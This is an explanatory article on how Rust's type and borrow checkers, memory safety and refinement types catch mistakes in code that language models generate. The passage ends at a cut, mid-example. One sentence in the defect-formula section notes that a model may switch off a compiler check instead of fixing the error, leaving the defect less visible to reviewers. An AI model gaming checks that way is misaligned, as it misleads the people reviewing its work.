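# Memory-safe languages and type systems as checkers of AI-generated code

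## What does a compiler check, and why does it matter for code a model writes?

A type system is the set of rules in a programming language that determine which operations a program may apply to which values. A type checker checks a program against those rules before it runs, then accepts or rejects it. In a few languages, the best known being Rust, the same kind of check also keeps programs from misusing the computer's memory, a common source of security holes in software written in C and C++. Engineers built these checks to catch human programmers' mistakes. The checks apply unchanged to code from language models, the AI systems that generate text and, increasingly, software, because a type checker examines only the program's text.

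### Types, and when a language checks them

A compiler translates source code, which is text in a language such as Rust or C, into machine instructions that a processor can execute. If the text breaks the rules of the language, the compiler prints an error message and produces no program. Many of those rules concern types. A type is a kind of value, such as a whole number, a piece of text or a list of dates, and it determines what a program may do with the value. For example, a program can add a whole number to another whole number but not to a list of dates.

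Here is a small function in Rust, followed by a call that misuses it:

```rust
fn plus_one(x: i32) -> i32 {
    x + 1
}

fn main() {
    plus_one("seven");
}
```

The first line declares that the function takes a whole number and returns one (`i32` is Rust's name for a 32-bit whole number). The call passes it text, so the compiler reports that it expected `i32` and found `&str`, a type for text, and doesn't produce a program to run. Rust's *Error code E0308*, the official documentation page for this class of error, uses the same function as an example.

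The same thing in Python looks like this:

```python
def plus_one(x):
    return x + 1

plus_one("seven")
```

Python accepts the file, starts to run it, and fails when it reaches the addition. *Errors and Exceptions*, a chapter of the official Python tutorial, shows the failure with a shorter example, `'2' + 2`, which raises a `TypeError` because Python can only join text to other text.

Rust has static typing, so it checks types before the program runs. Python has dynamic typing and checks them only while the program runs, though separate tools can check Python statically if the programmer adds optional type declarations. The Rust Book's *Data Types* explains that Rust's compiler must know the type of every variable but can usually infer it from how the program uses the value, so the programmer does not have to declare every type.

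In a four-line file the difference hardly matters, because the Python version fails the first time anyone runs it. But if the faulty call is inside a branch that runs only on 29 February, the Python program can work for years and then stop on that date. The Rust compiler rejects its version the first time anyone compiles it, even if the branch would never have run.

### Memory safety and undefined behaviour

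A running program keeps its data in memory, which is like a long row of numbered cells, and reserves stretches of the row as it needs them. Memory safety means that a program reads or writes memory only while it is entitled to use that memory.

A buffer overflow is a write beyond the end of a reserved stretch of memory. Suppose a program reserves 16 cells for a user name and copies in whatever the user typed, without checking the length. A name of 20 characters fills the 16 cells and then overwrites the next four. Those might hold another user's data or the address of the instruction the program should execute next, and an attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully can sometimes take over the program. Reading past the end is also dangerous. The Heartbleed bug of 2014, a missing length check in a widely used encryption library, let strangers read fragments of a server's memory.

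A use-after-free is a bug in which a program frees a block of memory but keeps its address and later reads or writes there. By then, another part of the program may have stored unrelated data in that memory. The bug is hard to find by reading the code because the line that frees the memory and the line that uses it can be in different files, and each is fine by itself.

Both mistakes are undefined behaviour in C, which means that the language allows any outcome, including one an attacker can exploit. The chapter *Unsafe Rust* in the Rust Book lists some possible results of using an arbitrary memory address: there may or may not be data there, the compiler may optimise the access away, or the program may crash. A crash is better than a program that keeps running with corrupted data and appears to work, because somebody notices the crash.

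A language can have either static typing or memory safety without the other. C checks types before the program runs but still allows both bugs above. Ordinary Python code has no static checking but is safe from both, because Python checks every list position at run time and reclaims memory automatically once nothing refers to it. That protection slows programs down, which is one reason operating systems and browsers were developed in C and C++. Rust aims to provide the same protection mostly at compile time, through rules about which part of a program owns a value and which parts may borrow it, but it still checks things like list positions at run time.

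### Why a sound checker rejects some good programs

The course text *Type Systems* uses a toy language to show how a tool can check a program without running it. The language has whole numbers, the truth values true and false, addition, and an if-expression that picks one of two branches. A program in this language can go wrong at run time in only two ways: it can try to add something that is not a number, or it can use an if-expression whose condition is not a truth value.

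The checker works out a type for every expression from the types of its parts. A number has type integer. A sum has type integer if both of its sides do; otherwise the checker reports an error. An if-expression passes if its condition is a truth value and its two branches have the same type, which becomes the type of the whole expression. The checker rejects `true + 3` without doing the addition, because the left side is a truth value.

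*Type Systems* then states the guarantee exactly. If the checker assigns type *t* to an expression, running the expression either produces a value of type *t* or goes on forever, which can happen only in larger languages than this one. It never ends in one of the errors the checker exists to prevent. A checker is sound if every program it accepts has the guaranteed property, and complete if it accepts every program that has the property. The toy checker is sound but incomplete. It rejects "if true then 7 else true" because 7 and true have different types, even though the expression always evaluates to 7.

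A checker for a language this small could avoid the fault altogether. Every toy program finishes, so the checker could run it and see whether an error occurs. Languages such as Rust and Python have loops that may run forever, and they can express any computation that a computer can carry out. For a language like that, every sound checker that always gives an answer rejects some harmless programs, and no series of patches can eliminate all of these rejections. This follows from Rice (1953), *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, which considers the sets of numbers that a program can list. Rice proved that if some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no general method can take any program and decide whether the set it lists has the property. Loosely, no tool can answer an interesting question about what programs do and be right about every program.

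*Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) gives a short argument for one case, that no tool can perfectly determine whether a variable keeps the same value throughout a run. The argument uses Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every other program, whether that program eventually stops. Suppose a perfect tool existed and was given a program that sets x to 17, runs an arbitrary program M, and then sets x to 18 if M finishes. The value of x stays at 17 exactly when M runs forever, so the tool would determine whether any M stops, which Turing proved impossible. If the program instead writes to memory it has already freed after M finishes, and M is chosen to make no memory errors of its own, the same argument rules out a perfect detector of use-after-free bugs.

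Møller and Schwartzbach prove that even among programs that always stop, no tool can decide in every case whether a program may fail, so infinite loops are not the only source of the difficulty. Their example of a short program that is hard to analyze has two lines. It reads three whole numbers and tests whether their cubes add up to 42. Whether it can ever output "true" was an open problem from 1954 until 2019, when a search using more than a million hours of computing found the numbers.

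So an automatic checker that always finishes has to be wrong about some programs, and its designers can only choose the direction of the error. Type systems usually err towards rejection. Soundness alone is cheap, since a checker that rejected everything would be perfectly sound. The hard part is to accept enough good programs to be worth using. (The word "sound" also needs some care. As Møller and Schwartzbach point out, people call a verification tool sound if it misses no error of its kind, and call an automated testing tool sound if every error it reports is real. Here it always has the verification meaning.)

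Rust makes this choice openly, and the Rust Book gives an example of a harmless function that the compiler rejects. `split_at_mut` takes a list and returns its two halves, both open to modification. This is safe because the halves do not overlap, but the obvious way to write the function does not compile because the compiler treats the halves as two modifiable references to the same list. Rust's standard library instead uses a block marked `unsafe`, where the programmer, rather than the compiler, is responsible for some of the memory-safety rules.

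A stricter compiler keeps more bugs out of the finished software, but it also rejects more correct code, which then has to be rewritten. Programmers complain about this rewriting, and many teams have stayed with more permissive languages because of it. A model can rewrite a function in seconds, so strictness is less of a burden than it used to be, provided the model can find a version the compiler accepts.

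### Tests, reviewers and the type checker

The two other standard ways to find mistakes are testing, where programmers run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with what they expected, and review, where another person reads the code.

A test can check nearly anything about a program's behaviour, but only for the inputs that somebody thought to try. Møller and Schwartzbach quote Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but never prove that there are none. They illustrate this with a C program of about twenty lines that writes to memory it has already freed, frees the same memory twice and makes several other pointer mistakes. The faulty code runs only when the program starts with an argument count of exactly 42, so a test suite that never uses that count misses every mistake. According to Møller and Schwartzbach, the standard warnings of gcc, a widely used C compiler,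 miss them too, so a compiler doesn't help if its language does not forbid the mistake.

A sound type checker establishes one fixed property for every input, including inputs nobody thought of, but it checks nothing else. The textbook chapter *Type Safety* illustrates this limit with arithmetic. A typed program can add without first testing that both operands are numbers, because the type system guarantees that they are. It must still test for zero before dividing, because ordinary types do not distinguish zero from other numbers. A type checker also cannot check whether code does what the programmer wanted. If the body of `plus_one` is changed to `x + 2`, the function still turns a whole number into a whole number, so the Rust compiler accepts it, although one ordinary test would catch the error.

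A human reviewer can notice the `x + 2` and also that the customer never asked for the function. But review is slow, and reviewers lose focus. In *The Compiler Is the Cheapest Eval You'll Ever Run*, Pan (2026) argues that teams spend heavily on test runs and on models that grade other models' code, while neglecting a strict type checker that is free and instant and gives the same answer every time. This is an opinion piece, and "instant" overstates the speed, since a large Rust project can take minutes to compile from scratch. Still, minutes of machine time cost much less than an hour of an engineer's time, and a coding agent (a model that writes code, runs tools such as the compiler and revises in a loop) can run the check after every edit.

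A type checker is also valuable for code written by models because its errors are independent of the model's. A model that misreads a task will often write tests that repeat the misreading, so the tests pass. A second model reviewing the code may have learned from much the same text and may miss the same mistakes. The type checker applies rules that people fixed before the model wrote anything, and persuasive comments or explanations don't affect the result. The checker can have bugs too, but there is no particular reason for them to coincide with the model's.

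### The verification advantage

Checking a piece of work is often easier than doing it, as when comparing a finished crossword with the printed solution. For software, the verification advantage is how much less effort it takes to establish that code is acceptable than to produce it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer needs four hours to write a feature and a colleague needs one hour to review it. Checking then takes a quarter as long as writing. If a model writes the same feature in one minute and the review still takes an hour, checking takes sixty times as long as writing.

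MIT Sloan, the business school, describes research that makes this point about AI in general: work becomes easier to produce, but its quality does not become easier to judge. A Place for Mom, an American firm that helps families find care for older relatives, built a software platform with coding agents from the start. In ten months its team opened 3,478 pull requests, which are proposed code changes awaiting approval, and merged 2,822 of them, according to AAIF's *Code Is Cheap Proof Is the Bottleneck*. That is about 16 proposals per working day. The team used a ten-stage review pipeline with several agents, so human readers did not do all the reviewing. The figures come from an industry blog and concern a single team, so they show what is possible but are weak evidence of what is typical.

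A type checker keeps a large verification advantage for the property it covers, because the cost of running it is close to nothing however the code came about. How much this helps the people who must deal with everything else depends on how many mistakes it removes. A simple account is:

*defects left for a reviewer = volume of code × defects per line × (1 − share the checker excludes)*

In another invented example, a team produces 100,000 lines of code with 5 defects per 1,000 lines, or 500 defects in total. If the type checker excludes 40% of them, 300 are left for the reviewer. The team then adopts coding agents, and the volume doubles to 200,000 lines with the same defect rate. Now there are 1,000 defects, and the checker leaves 600, which is more than the 500 the team started with before any checking. To get back to 300, the checker would have to exclude 70% of the defects, or 94% if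 the volume had grown tenfold.

The share of defects the compiler excludes therefore has to keep rising as the volume of code grows, but it can't rise forever because the type system doesn't cover some defects, such as the `x + 2` kind. Lowering the defect rate would work just as well. If the number of defects per line halves while the volume of code doubles, the reviewer has the same number of defects to find as before.

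The formula treats its three quantities as independent, but they may not be. A model may make more mistakes per line in a strict language if it saw less of that language in training, so switching languages could raise both the excluded share and the defect rate. The excluded share also depends on the team's other checks, since the compiler saves the reviewer no work by catching a bug that the tests would have caught anyway. The formula may also understate the compiler's benefit, because it doesn't account for severity, and a single exploitable memory error can matter more than fifty misspelt labels. It also leaves out the time reviewers save when they can stop looking for a whole class of bug. Finally, a defect counts as excluded only if the model responds to the error message by correcting the mistake. If the model switches off the check instead, the defect is still in the program, and the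 reviewer has less reason to suspect it.

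## How does Rust rule out memory errors and data races?

The Rust compiler tracks which variable owns each value and which other parts of the program may currently read or change it. A part of the compiler called the borrow checker enforces these rules. A program that follows them cannot free memory too early, free it twice, or let one thread change data while another is using it. This tracking happens during compilation, so it does not slow down the finished program.

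### One owner per value

A program that stores data of unpredictable size, such as text a user types, must request memory while it runs and free it later. In C, the programmer must free each block of memory by hand, exactly once, after its last use. *What Is Ownership?*, a chapter of the Rust Book, lists the three rules that replace this duty in Rust. Every value has an owner, it has only one owner at a time, and the program releases it when the owner goes out of scope. The owner is usually a variable, and its scope normally ends at the closing bracket of the block that declares it.

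```rust
fn greet() {
    let name = String::from("Ada");
    println!("Hello, {name}");
}   // the program frees the text here
```

The compiler inserts the instruction that frees the text, so the programmer can neither forget it nor write it twice. But a simple assignment could still cause trouble:

```rust
let a = String::from("Ada");
let b = a;
println!("{a}");   // error E0382
```

A `String` consists of its text and a small record of the text's address, length and reserved space. The second line copies only the record, so `a` and `b` contain the same address. If both variables were owners, the program would free the same memory twice at the end of the block, which can corrupt memory. Rust therefore treats the assignment as a move, which passes ownership to `b`. The program can no longer use `a`, so the third line does not compile. A programmer who wants two independent texts writes `a.clone()`,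 which copies the text as well. Whole numbers have no separately stored part, so Rust copies them and both variables stay usable.

Passing a value to a function also moves it. Without borrowing, a program could not print a text and then use it again unless the printing function returned the text.

### Many readers or one writer

Borrowing a value creates a reference, which gives access to the value without owning it. A shared reference, written `&v`, allows only reading, while a mutable reference, written `&mut v`, also allows changing the value. At any point in the program, a value may have any number of shared references or a single mutable reference, but not both. The owner can only read the value while a shared reference is in use, and cannot access it at all while a mutable reference is in use.

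Brown University's *References and Borrowing*, a chapter from a teaching edition of the Rust Book, explains that the rule exists because letting two variables lead to the same data and changing data are each harmless alone but dangerous together. If code frees or rearranges the data through one variable, the other may still contain an address that is no longer valid.

A growable array shows how this happens. Here is the mistake in C++:

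```cpp
std::vector<int> scores = {10, 20, 30};
int& first = scores[0];
scores.push_back(40);
std::cout << first;
```

A vector is C++'s growable array, and it keeps its elements side by side in one block of memory. With invented addresses, the program can run like this:

1. The vector has room for exactly three numbers and stores them in slots 100 to 102.
2. The reference `first` contains the address 100.
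3. Appending 40 requires a fourth slot, but slot 103 may belong to something else. The vector reserves a larger block at slots 500 to 505, copies the three numbers there, adds the 40 and frees the old block.
4. The last line reads slot 100, which the program has already freed.

The C++ compiler accepts this program. It will often print 10 because nothing has overwritten the old block yet, and a test that checks for 10 will then pass. In a larger program, slot 100 may by then contain part of a password. If the vector had had spare room, it would not have moved its elements, and the program would have been correct. So whether the last two lines are safe depends on how much memory the vector reserved earlier, perhaps in another file.

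Here is the same program in Rust:

```rust
let mut scores = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = &scores[0];
scores.push(40);
println!("{first}");
```

The compiler rejects this program with error E0502, "cannot borrow `scores` as mutable because it is also borrowed as immutable". Brown University's *Storing Lists of Values with Vectors* shows the full message for a nearly identical program. The message marks the line that creates the shared reference, the line that calls `push`, and the later line that uses the reference.

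Line two creates a shared reference to the contents of `scores`, and line four uses it, so the reference is in use from line two to line four. Appending changes the vector, so the declaration of `push` requires a mutable reference to it. Line three would therefore create a mutable reference while a shared one is in use, which the rule forbids. The borrow checker can detect this from the declaration of `push`, without checking how much room the vector has or whether it will move its elements.

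If the programmer swaps the last two lines, the program compiles, because nothing uses `first` after the program prints the text. The programmer can also write `let first = scores[0];`, which copies the number instead of referring to it. *Borrow Errors*, a page from Google's Rust course, shows a related mistake in which a loop goes through a vector and appends to it on every pass. The loop uses a reference to the vector until it finishes, so the compiler rejects that append too.

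### Lifetimes

In the example above, one function creates the reference and uses it. In most programs, references pass through many functions, and the compiler has to track how long each one stays in use. The stretch of code from a reference's creation to its last use is its lifetime. A function's declaration can connect the lifetime of its result to the lifetime of an argument:

```rust
fn first_of<'a>(list: &'a Vec<i32>) -> &'a i32 {
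    &list[0]
}
```

The name `'a` stands for a lifetime. Because it appears on both the argument and the result, `list` stays borrowed for as long as the caller uses the result. If the earlier program had used `let first = first_of(&scores);`, the compiler would have rejected the append in the same way, without examining the body of `first_of`, which it checks separately. That check would fail if the body returned a reference to one of the function's own variables, because the program releases their memory when the function ends.

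Programmers can usually leave lifetimes out, because when a function takes only one reference, any reference it returns must come from that argument. The compiler cannot infer the lifetime in an example from Brown University, where a function takes a list of texts and a default text and returns a reference to a text. The declaration doesn't show whether the result points into the list or at the default, so a caller would not know which of them has to stay in memory. The compiler therefore reports error E0106 and requires an explicit lifetime.

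How Rust defines a lifetime affects how many correct programs compile. Until the end of 2018, the compiler treated a stored reference as live until the end of the enclosing block, even if nothing used it again, so it would have rejected the repaired example with the swapped lines. The compiler now ends the lifetime at the last use, which lets it accept more correct programs while still rejecting the dangerous ones.

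### Threads, Send and Sync

A program can run several sequences of instructions, called threads, at the same time. In a data race, two threads access the same memory without coordination, and at least one of them writes to it. In C++ and Rust a data race is undefined behaviour, so the consequences can be as bad as those of a use-after-free.

A data race requires two threads to access the same data while at least one of them writes to it, and the borrowing rules already forbid most cases of this. If one thread sends a vector to another, ownership moves with it and the sender can no longer use it. If two threads have shared references to a vector, both can read it safely because neither can change it.

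Some programs do need data that several parts can change, such as a counter that many functions increase. For these, Rust's standard library has types that allow changes through a shared reference, under restrictions. *RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018), a paper about whether Rust's rules guarantee safety, explains the restrictions using two of these types, `Cell` and `Mutex`.

A `Cell<i32>` contains one number. Its `get` function returns a copy of the number, and `set` replaces it. No function returns a reference to the inside of the cell, so replacing the number cannot leave a reference to a value that no longer exists. Replacing it is therefore safe in a single thread, but if one thread calls `set` while another calls `get`, the program has a data race.

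Rust excludes this case with two markers on types. A type is Send if a program may move its values to another thread, and Sync if several threads may have shared references to the same value. A type `T` is Sync exactly when the reference type `&T` is Send. The compiler normally works out both markers from a type's parts, and a library author who sets them by hand must use the keyword `unsafe`. A `Cell<i32>` is Send but not Sync, so a program can move one to another thread but cannot share it between threads. The functions that start threads accept only code whose captured values are all Send. The compiler therefore rejects a program that shares a `Cell` between two threads, because a reference to the `Cell` is not Send.

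A `Mutex` is the version for several threads. A `Mutex<Vec<i32>>` contains a vector, and a thread must call `lock` before using it. That call waits until no other thread has the lock, then returns a guard that gives access to the vector. When the guard goes out of scope, the program releases the lock. The borrow checker makes sure that no reference to the vector outlasts the guard. In C++, the lock and the data are usually separate objects, so a programmer can use the data without taking the lock. Rust still allows some mistakes with threads, such as two threads waiting forever for each other's locks.

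### Checks that happen while the program runs

A compiler cannot generally determine whether a position in an array is valid, because the position may come from a file or a user. Rust therefore compiles `scores[100]` even if `scores` has three elements. When the program reaches that line, it compares 100 with the length and panics, stopping in a controlled way before it reads anything. The comparison takes a little time, but the compiler can omit it where it can show that the position is always in range.

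Programmers can also write `scores.get(100)`, which returns `None` if there is no such element. The program must then handle the missing element before it can continue. Brown University recommends this form when out-of-range positions are normal, for example because people mistype numbers. A panic protects memory, but it can still take a whole service offline.

The library type `RefCell` checks the borrowing rule at run time instead of compile time. It counts the references to its content and panics if code tries to take a mutable reference while another reference exists. This is useful for programs that obey the rule in ways the compiler cannot verify, but a violation shows up only when the faulty line runs.

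| Mistake | When Rust detects it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Using a value after moving it | Compile time | Error E0382 |
| Changing a value while a shared reference is in use | Compile time | Error E0502 |
| Keeping a reference longer than the value it points to | Compile time | Error E0597 |
| Sharing a `Cell` between threads | Compile time | Error E0277 |
| Reading past the end of an array | Run time | Panic, or `None` from `get` |
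| Breaking the borrowing rule inside a `RefCell` | Run time | Panic |

### Correct programs that the borrow checker rejects

The borrow checker is incomplete, like the toy checker in *Type Systems*, and it rejects a harmless version of the scores example. If the programmer creates the vector with `Vec::with_capacity(10)` and fills in three numbers, there is room for ten, so appending a fourth cannot move the elements and the reference stays valid. The compiler still reports E0502, because the declaration of `push` is the same whatever the vector's capacity.

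*Simple borrow checker problem*, a thread on the Rust users' forum, gives a more practical example. A programmer wants to add the numbers in the second inner list of `vv`, a list of lists, to those in the first, and calls a function with a mutable reference to `vv[0]` and a shared reference to `vv[1]`. The call is safe, but the compiler rejects it, as it does the obvious version of `split_at_mut`, because it treats both references as borrows of the whole outer list. Another user suggests `split_first_mut`, a similar library function that returns the first element and the rest as separate references.

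The programmer then adds that the two positions will really come from variables and may be equal. If they are equal, the function would change a list while reading it, so the compiler would be right to reject the code. Rust's standard library has included `get_disjoint_mut` for this situation since version 1.86, released in 2025. It checks at run time that the positions differ before it returns the references.

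The compiler also rejects some safe programs because it relies on a function's declaration when checking calls to it. Suppose a structure contains a table and a list, and a helper function returns a mutable reference to one entry of the table. While that reference is in use, the program cannot append to the list, because the helper's declaration borrows the whole structure. If the programmer copies the helper's code into the calling function, the program compiles, because the compiler tracks the table and the list separately within one function.

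### Garbage-collected languages and the exception in Go

Java and Go prevent use-after-free bugs much as Python does, by freeing a value only when the program can no longer reach it. Their garbage collectors search for such values while the program runs, whereas Python mostly counts the references to each value. Programmers don't need lifetimes and can link values however they like, but the program may pause during collection.

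The scores example is memory-safe in Go, though the result may be surprising:

```go
scores := []int{10, 20, 30}
first := &scores[0]
scores = append(scores, 40)
scores[0] = 99
fmt.Println(*first)   // prints 10
```

Appending copies the numbers to a new array, but the old array stays in memory because `first` still points into it. The program writes 99 to the new array, so the last line prints the old value. If the original array had had spare room, the program would have printed 99. Garbage collection prevents the memory error but leaves a bug that depends on the array's capacity, while Rust's borrowing rule prevents both.

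Garbage collection alone does not stop data races from corrupting memory. *There is no memory safety without thread safety* (Jung, 2025) describes two ways to prevent this. Languages such as Java, C#, OCaml and JavaScript keep programs within the rules of the language even if their threads race. A Java program with a race may read an outdated value or an unexpected null, but it never follows an invalid address. This guarantee restricts compiler optimisations, and the language can never rely on two neighbouring words of memory being consistent with each other. Rust, and more recently Swift with its "strict concurrency" mode, instead use the type system to exclude most races before the program runs.

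Go does neither, and Jung shows the consequence with a short program that uses no unsafe features. A Go variable of an interface type can hold values of different types. Go stores it as two machine words, one pointing to the functions for the current type and the other to the data. In Jung's program, one type contains the number 42 and the other contains the address of a number. One thread keeps switching a variable between the two types while another keeps calling its `get` function.

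Each switch takes two separate writes. If the second thread reads the variable between them, it can get the functions of the address type together with the data of the number type. The `get` function then treats 42 as an address, and the program crashes when it tries to read from 0x2a, which is 42 in hexadecimal. Jung notes that the same trick could turn any chosen number into an address and corrupt memory anywhere. *Ice cream makers and data races* shows the same mix-up with two types called Ben and Jerry, where Jerry's greeting function can run on Ben's data.

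According to Go's official specification, *The Go Memory Model* (2022), most races in Go have a limited number of outcomes, but races on interface values, maps, slices and strings can lead to "arbitrary memory corruption". A slice is Go's view of an array and includes an address and a length. If a thread reads the address of a short array together with the length of a long one, the bounds check uses the wrong length and lets an invalid access through.

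Go comes with a race detector, which Jung says quickly finds the race in the example. But the detector only finds races that occur while the program runs, so unlike Rust's compile-time check, it depends on the tests. Jung still places Go much closer to the safe languages than to C, and thinks it plausible that races are less useful to attackers than ordinary buffer overflows.

### How researchers proved that the rules work

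To be sure that Rust's rules let no dangerous program through, researchers have to prove it, and they have a long tradition to build on. In *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming*, Milner (1978) proved soundness by giving each type a meaning and showing that accepted programs respect it. Wright and Felleisen (1994), in *A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness*, introduced a simpler method that became the standard one. It treats running a program as a series of small steps and proves two statements about a single step:

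- Progress: an expression that passes the type checker is either a finished value or can take another step.
- Preservation: if an expression that passes the type checker takes a step, the result passes too and has the same type.

In the toy language of numbers and truth values, `if true then 1 + 2 else 5` steps to `1 + 2` and then to `3`, and all three expressions have type integer. The expression `true + 3` is stuck because it isn't a finished value and the language has no rule for adding a number to a truth value. Progress means that any expression the checker accepts is either finished or can take a step. Preservation means that the checker would also accept the result of that step, so progress applies again. This repeats at every step, so an accepted program never gets stuck. To cover memory safety, researchers define the steps so that a program also gets stuck if it reads freed memory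 or has a data race.

The proofs of progress and preservation go through the typing rules one at a time, so they need a fixed list of rules. Unsafe Rust does not fit this method because, as *Modular Formal Verification of Rust Programs with Unsafe Blocks* (2022) explains, it does not pass the rules of safe Rust, and rules loose enough to admit it would no longer guarantee safety. Researchers can't leave unsafe code out either, because `Cell`, `Mutex` and many other parts of the standard library contain it, and almost every real program uses them.

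Jung and colleagues therefore went back to proofs based on the meaning of types. They designed λRust, a small formal language with Rust's central features. For each type, they defined what it means to own a value of the type and what it means to have a shared reference to one. They wrote these definitions in Iris, a logic in which ownership of a piece of memory is something that two parties cannot both have. The safety argument then has three parts:

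1. Every typing rule is correct according to these meanings, so all safe code respects them.
2. A program that respects the meanings never gets stuck, so it makes no invalid memory access and has no data race.
3. For each library with unsafe code inside, every public function respects the meaning of its declared type.

RustBelt proves the first two parts once for the whole language. The third has to be proved separately for each library that uses unsafe code. For `Mutex`, the invariant is that a shared mutex is either locked, and the thread that locked it controls the content, or unlocked, and the mutex owns the content. The proof shows that locking and unlocking preserve this invariant whatever safe code calls them and in whatever order. For `Cell`, the meaning of a shared reference depends on which thread has it. This dependence on threads gives `Send` and `Sync` precise definitions: a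 type is `Send` if owning a value of that type means the same in every thread, and `Sync` if sharing one does.

All these proofs are in Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. They cover `Cell`, `RefCell`, `Mutex`, `RwLock`, the reference-counted types `Rc` and `Arc`, and four library functions. The work also uncovered a bug in the standard library that Rust's developers then fixed. Rust had allowed threads to share the guard of a mutex that contained a `Cell`, so two threads could use the same `Cell` at once.

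Another advantage of a meaning-based proof is that separately verified libraries remain safe in combination. In 2015, Rust's developers learned that a library function for starting threads relied on certain clean-up code always running, while the reference-counting library let safe programs skip that code. Each library seemed fine by itself. Under RustBelt's approach, verification of the thread library would have failed because the proof could not assume that the clean-up code runs.

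The paper lists several limits to this result. λRust is a model of the language, so the proof does not cover the real compiler, and the verified libraries are versions rewritten in λRust. The model leaves out the clean-up after a panic, the automatic release of values at the end of a scope, and some faster ways for threads to communicate. *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?* (2020) adds that such manual proofs are unlikely to scale to all Rust code, though they may be feasible for the standard library and other widely used libraries. *Annotating and Auditing the Safety Properties of Unsafe Rust* (2025) cites later projects that continue the work, including RustHornBelt, RefinedRust and an effort to verify the standard library.

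According to the proof, if a language model writes only safe Rust, its program is as safe as the compiler and the libraries it uses, and nobody has to prove anything new about it. If the model adds an unsafe block, the program needs a new safety proof, but the compiler accepts the program with or without one.

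## How many other mistakes can stricter types catch?

Ownership rules deal with memory and threads, but a program can follow all of them and still pay the wrong person. A type system can catch many of these other mistakes too, if the programmer puts more information into the types. Sometimes this takes only a line or two. In the most laborious case, the programmer states exactly what a function must do, and a tool requires a mathematical proof that the function does it. Types that cover more leave less to check in the finished code, but somebody has to state more beforehand.

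### Missing values and forgotten cases

Suppose a program looks up a bank account that does not exist. In C or Java, the lookup function would usually return null, a special value meaning "nothing here". The declared type of the result is the same whether or not the account exists, so the compiler does not report an error if the calling code omits a check for null. The program then fails when it uses null as an account.

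Ordinary Rust references are never null. A function whose result may be missing returns an `Option`, which is either `Some` with a value inside or `None`:

```rust
fn find_account(number: u64) -> Option<Account> { ... }

let account = find_account(4711);
println!("{}", account.balance);   // error E0609
```

The compiler rejects the last line because an `Account` has a balance but an `Option<Account>` does not. The program has to deal with both possibilities first:

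```rust
match find_account(4711) {
    Some(account) => println!("{}", account.balance),
    None => println!("No such account"),
}
```

So the programmer writes `Option` in the declaration and an extra branch at each use. A programmer in a hurry can call `unwrap` instead, which takes the value out and panics if there is none. That moves the failure back to run time, though a reviewer can search the code for `unwrap`.

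A plain `Account`, on the other hand, is always there, which is useful to know when a model writes the code. Tratt (2026), in *Local Reasoning for Global Properties*, finds that AI often writes good code within one function but struggles when the code requires understanding the whole program. He thinks the easiest sign to spot is a growing number of unnecessary defensive checks. Each one looks harmless but suggests to later readers that the program can get into a state that never occurs. In Java, whether a null check is necessary may depend on code in another file. If a Rust function takes a plain `Account`, its declaration alone shows that no such check is needed.

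Rust also requires a `match` to cover every case. Here is one that does not:

```rust
enum Status { Pending, Paid, Failed }

match status {
    Status::Pending => println!("On its way"),
    Status::Paid => println!("Done"),
}   // error E0004
```

The compiler reports that `Failed` is missing. This check becomes more valuable as a program grows. If somebody adds a fourth status, `Refunded`, a year later, the compiler points out every `match` that does not cover it. A coding agent that has read three files out of a hundred therefore learns about the places it has not seen. Ending a `match` with a catch-all branch such as `_ => println!("Done")` removes this benefit. The compiler will then accept the new status without an error, and customers will see refunded payments as done.

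### A transfer that can go wrong in three ways

Here is a function that moves money between two accounts, with two faulty calls:

```rust
fn transfer(from: u64, to: u64, pence: i64) { ... }

transfer(shop, customer, 500);     // accounts swapped
transfer(customer, shop, -500);    // takes money from the shop
```

Account numbers have the type `u64`, a whole number that cannot be negative, and the amount has the type `i64`, which can be. The customer wants to pay the shop five pounds, but both calls move the money the other way. The program could also make either call before the customer has logged in. The compiler accepts all of this. (If a call contained both mistakes, they would cancel out, and a test of the final balances would pass.)

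The swapped accounts are the cheapest to prevent. The programmer gives each role its own type:

```rust
struct Payer(u64);
struct Payee(u64);

fn transfer(from: Payer, to: Payee, pence: i64) { ... }
```

`Payer` and `Payee` are each a wrapper around one number and normally add no work when the program runs. If a call passes a `Payee` as the first argument, the compiler reports E0308, the same error as for `plus_one("seven")`. A single `AccountNumber` type for both arguments would have kept account numbers apart from amounts but would not have caught the swap. The programmer can still make the mistake when creating the wrapper, by writing `Payer(shop)`, but the program may create it in only one place, where it reads the payment form, and pass it on to fifty others.

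The same method works for units of measurement. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program supplied thruster data in pound-force seconds and another read the numbers as newton-seconds. A wrapper type for each unit would let a type checker reject this mix-up within one program, but programs that exchange files must also record the unit in the file.

To prevent transfers before login, the programmer can use typestate, which means that the type of a value reflects its current state and each operation exists only in the right state:

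```rust
impl Guest {
    fn log_in(self, password: &str) -> Result<Session, Guest> { ... }
}

impl Session {
    fn transfer(&mut self, from: Payer, to: Payee, pence: i64) { ... }
    fn log_out(self) -> Guest { ... }
}
```

A visitor starts as a `Guest`. A correct password turns the `Guest` into a `Session`, and a wrong one returns the `Guest`. If the module provides no other way to create a `Session`, code outside the module cannot transfer money before login, because a `Guest` has no `transfer` function. The compiler reports error E0599 if code tries to call `transfer` on a `Guest`.

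Typestate works particularly well in Rust because of ownership. `log_out` takes the session itself rather than a reference, so the session moves into the function and the caller can no longer use it. In Java, a programmer could still call `transfer` on the old variable after logging out. However, somebody has to work out the states and the steps between them, and write a type for each state. Typestate also covers only changes that the program makes itself. If the bank ends a session after ten idle minutes, `transfer` has to check for that at run time.

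To catch the remaining mistake, the negative amount, the programmer can change the amount's type to `u64`, and the compiler will reject `-500`. Kern (2025) points out in *Safe Coding* that Rust's own vector also uses unsigned numbers for its positions, so it only has to check the upper limit. But unsigned subtraction can still go wrong. If a program subtracts 5 from 3 as `u64` values, a test build panics, while a release build with the usual settings wraps around and continues with 18,446,744,073,709,551,614.

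A bank also needs the amount to be above zero and no larger than the balance. No ordinary Rust type can express the second condition, because the balance changes while the program runs. Refinement types can, by attaching a logical condition to an ordinary type. Liquid Haskell adds them to the language Haskell, and Flux adds them to Rust:

```rust
#[spec(fn(balance: i64, i64{v: 0 < v && v <= balance}) -> i64{v: 0 <= v})]
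fn withdraw(balance: i64, pence: i64) -> i64 {
    balance - pence
}
```

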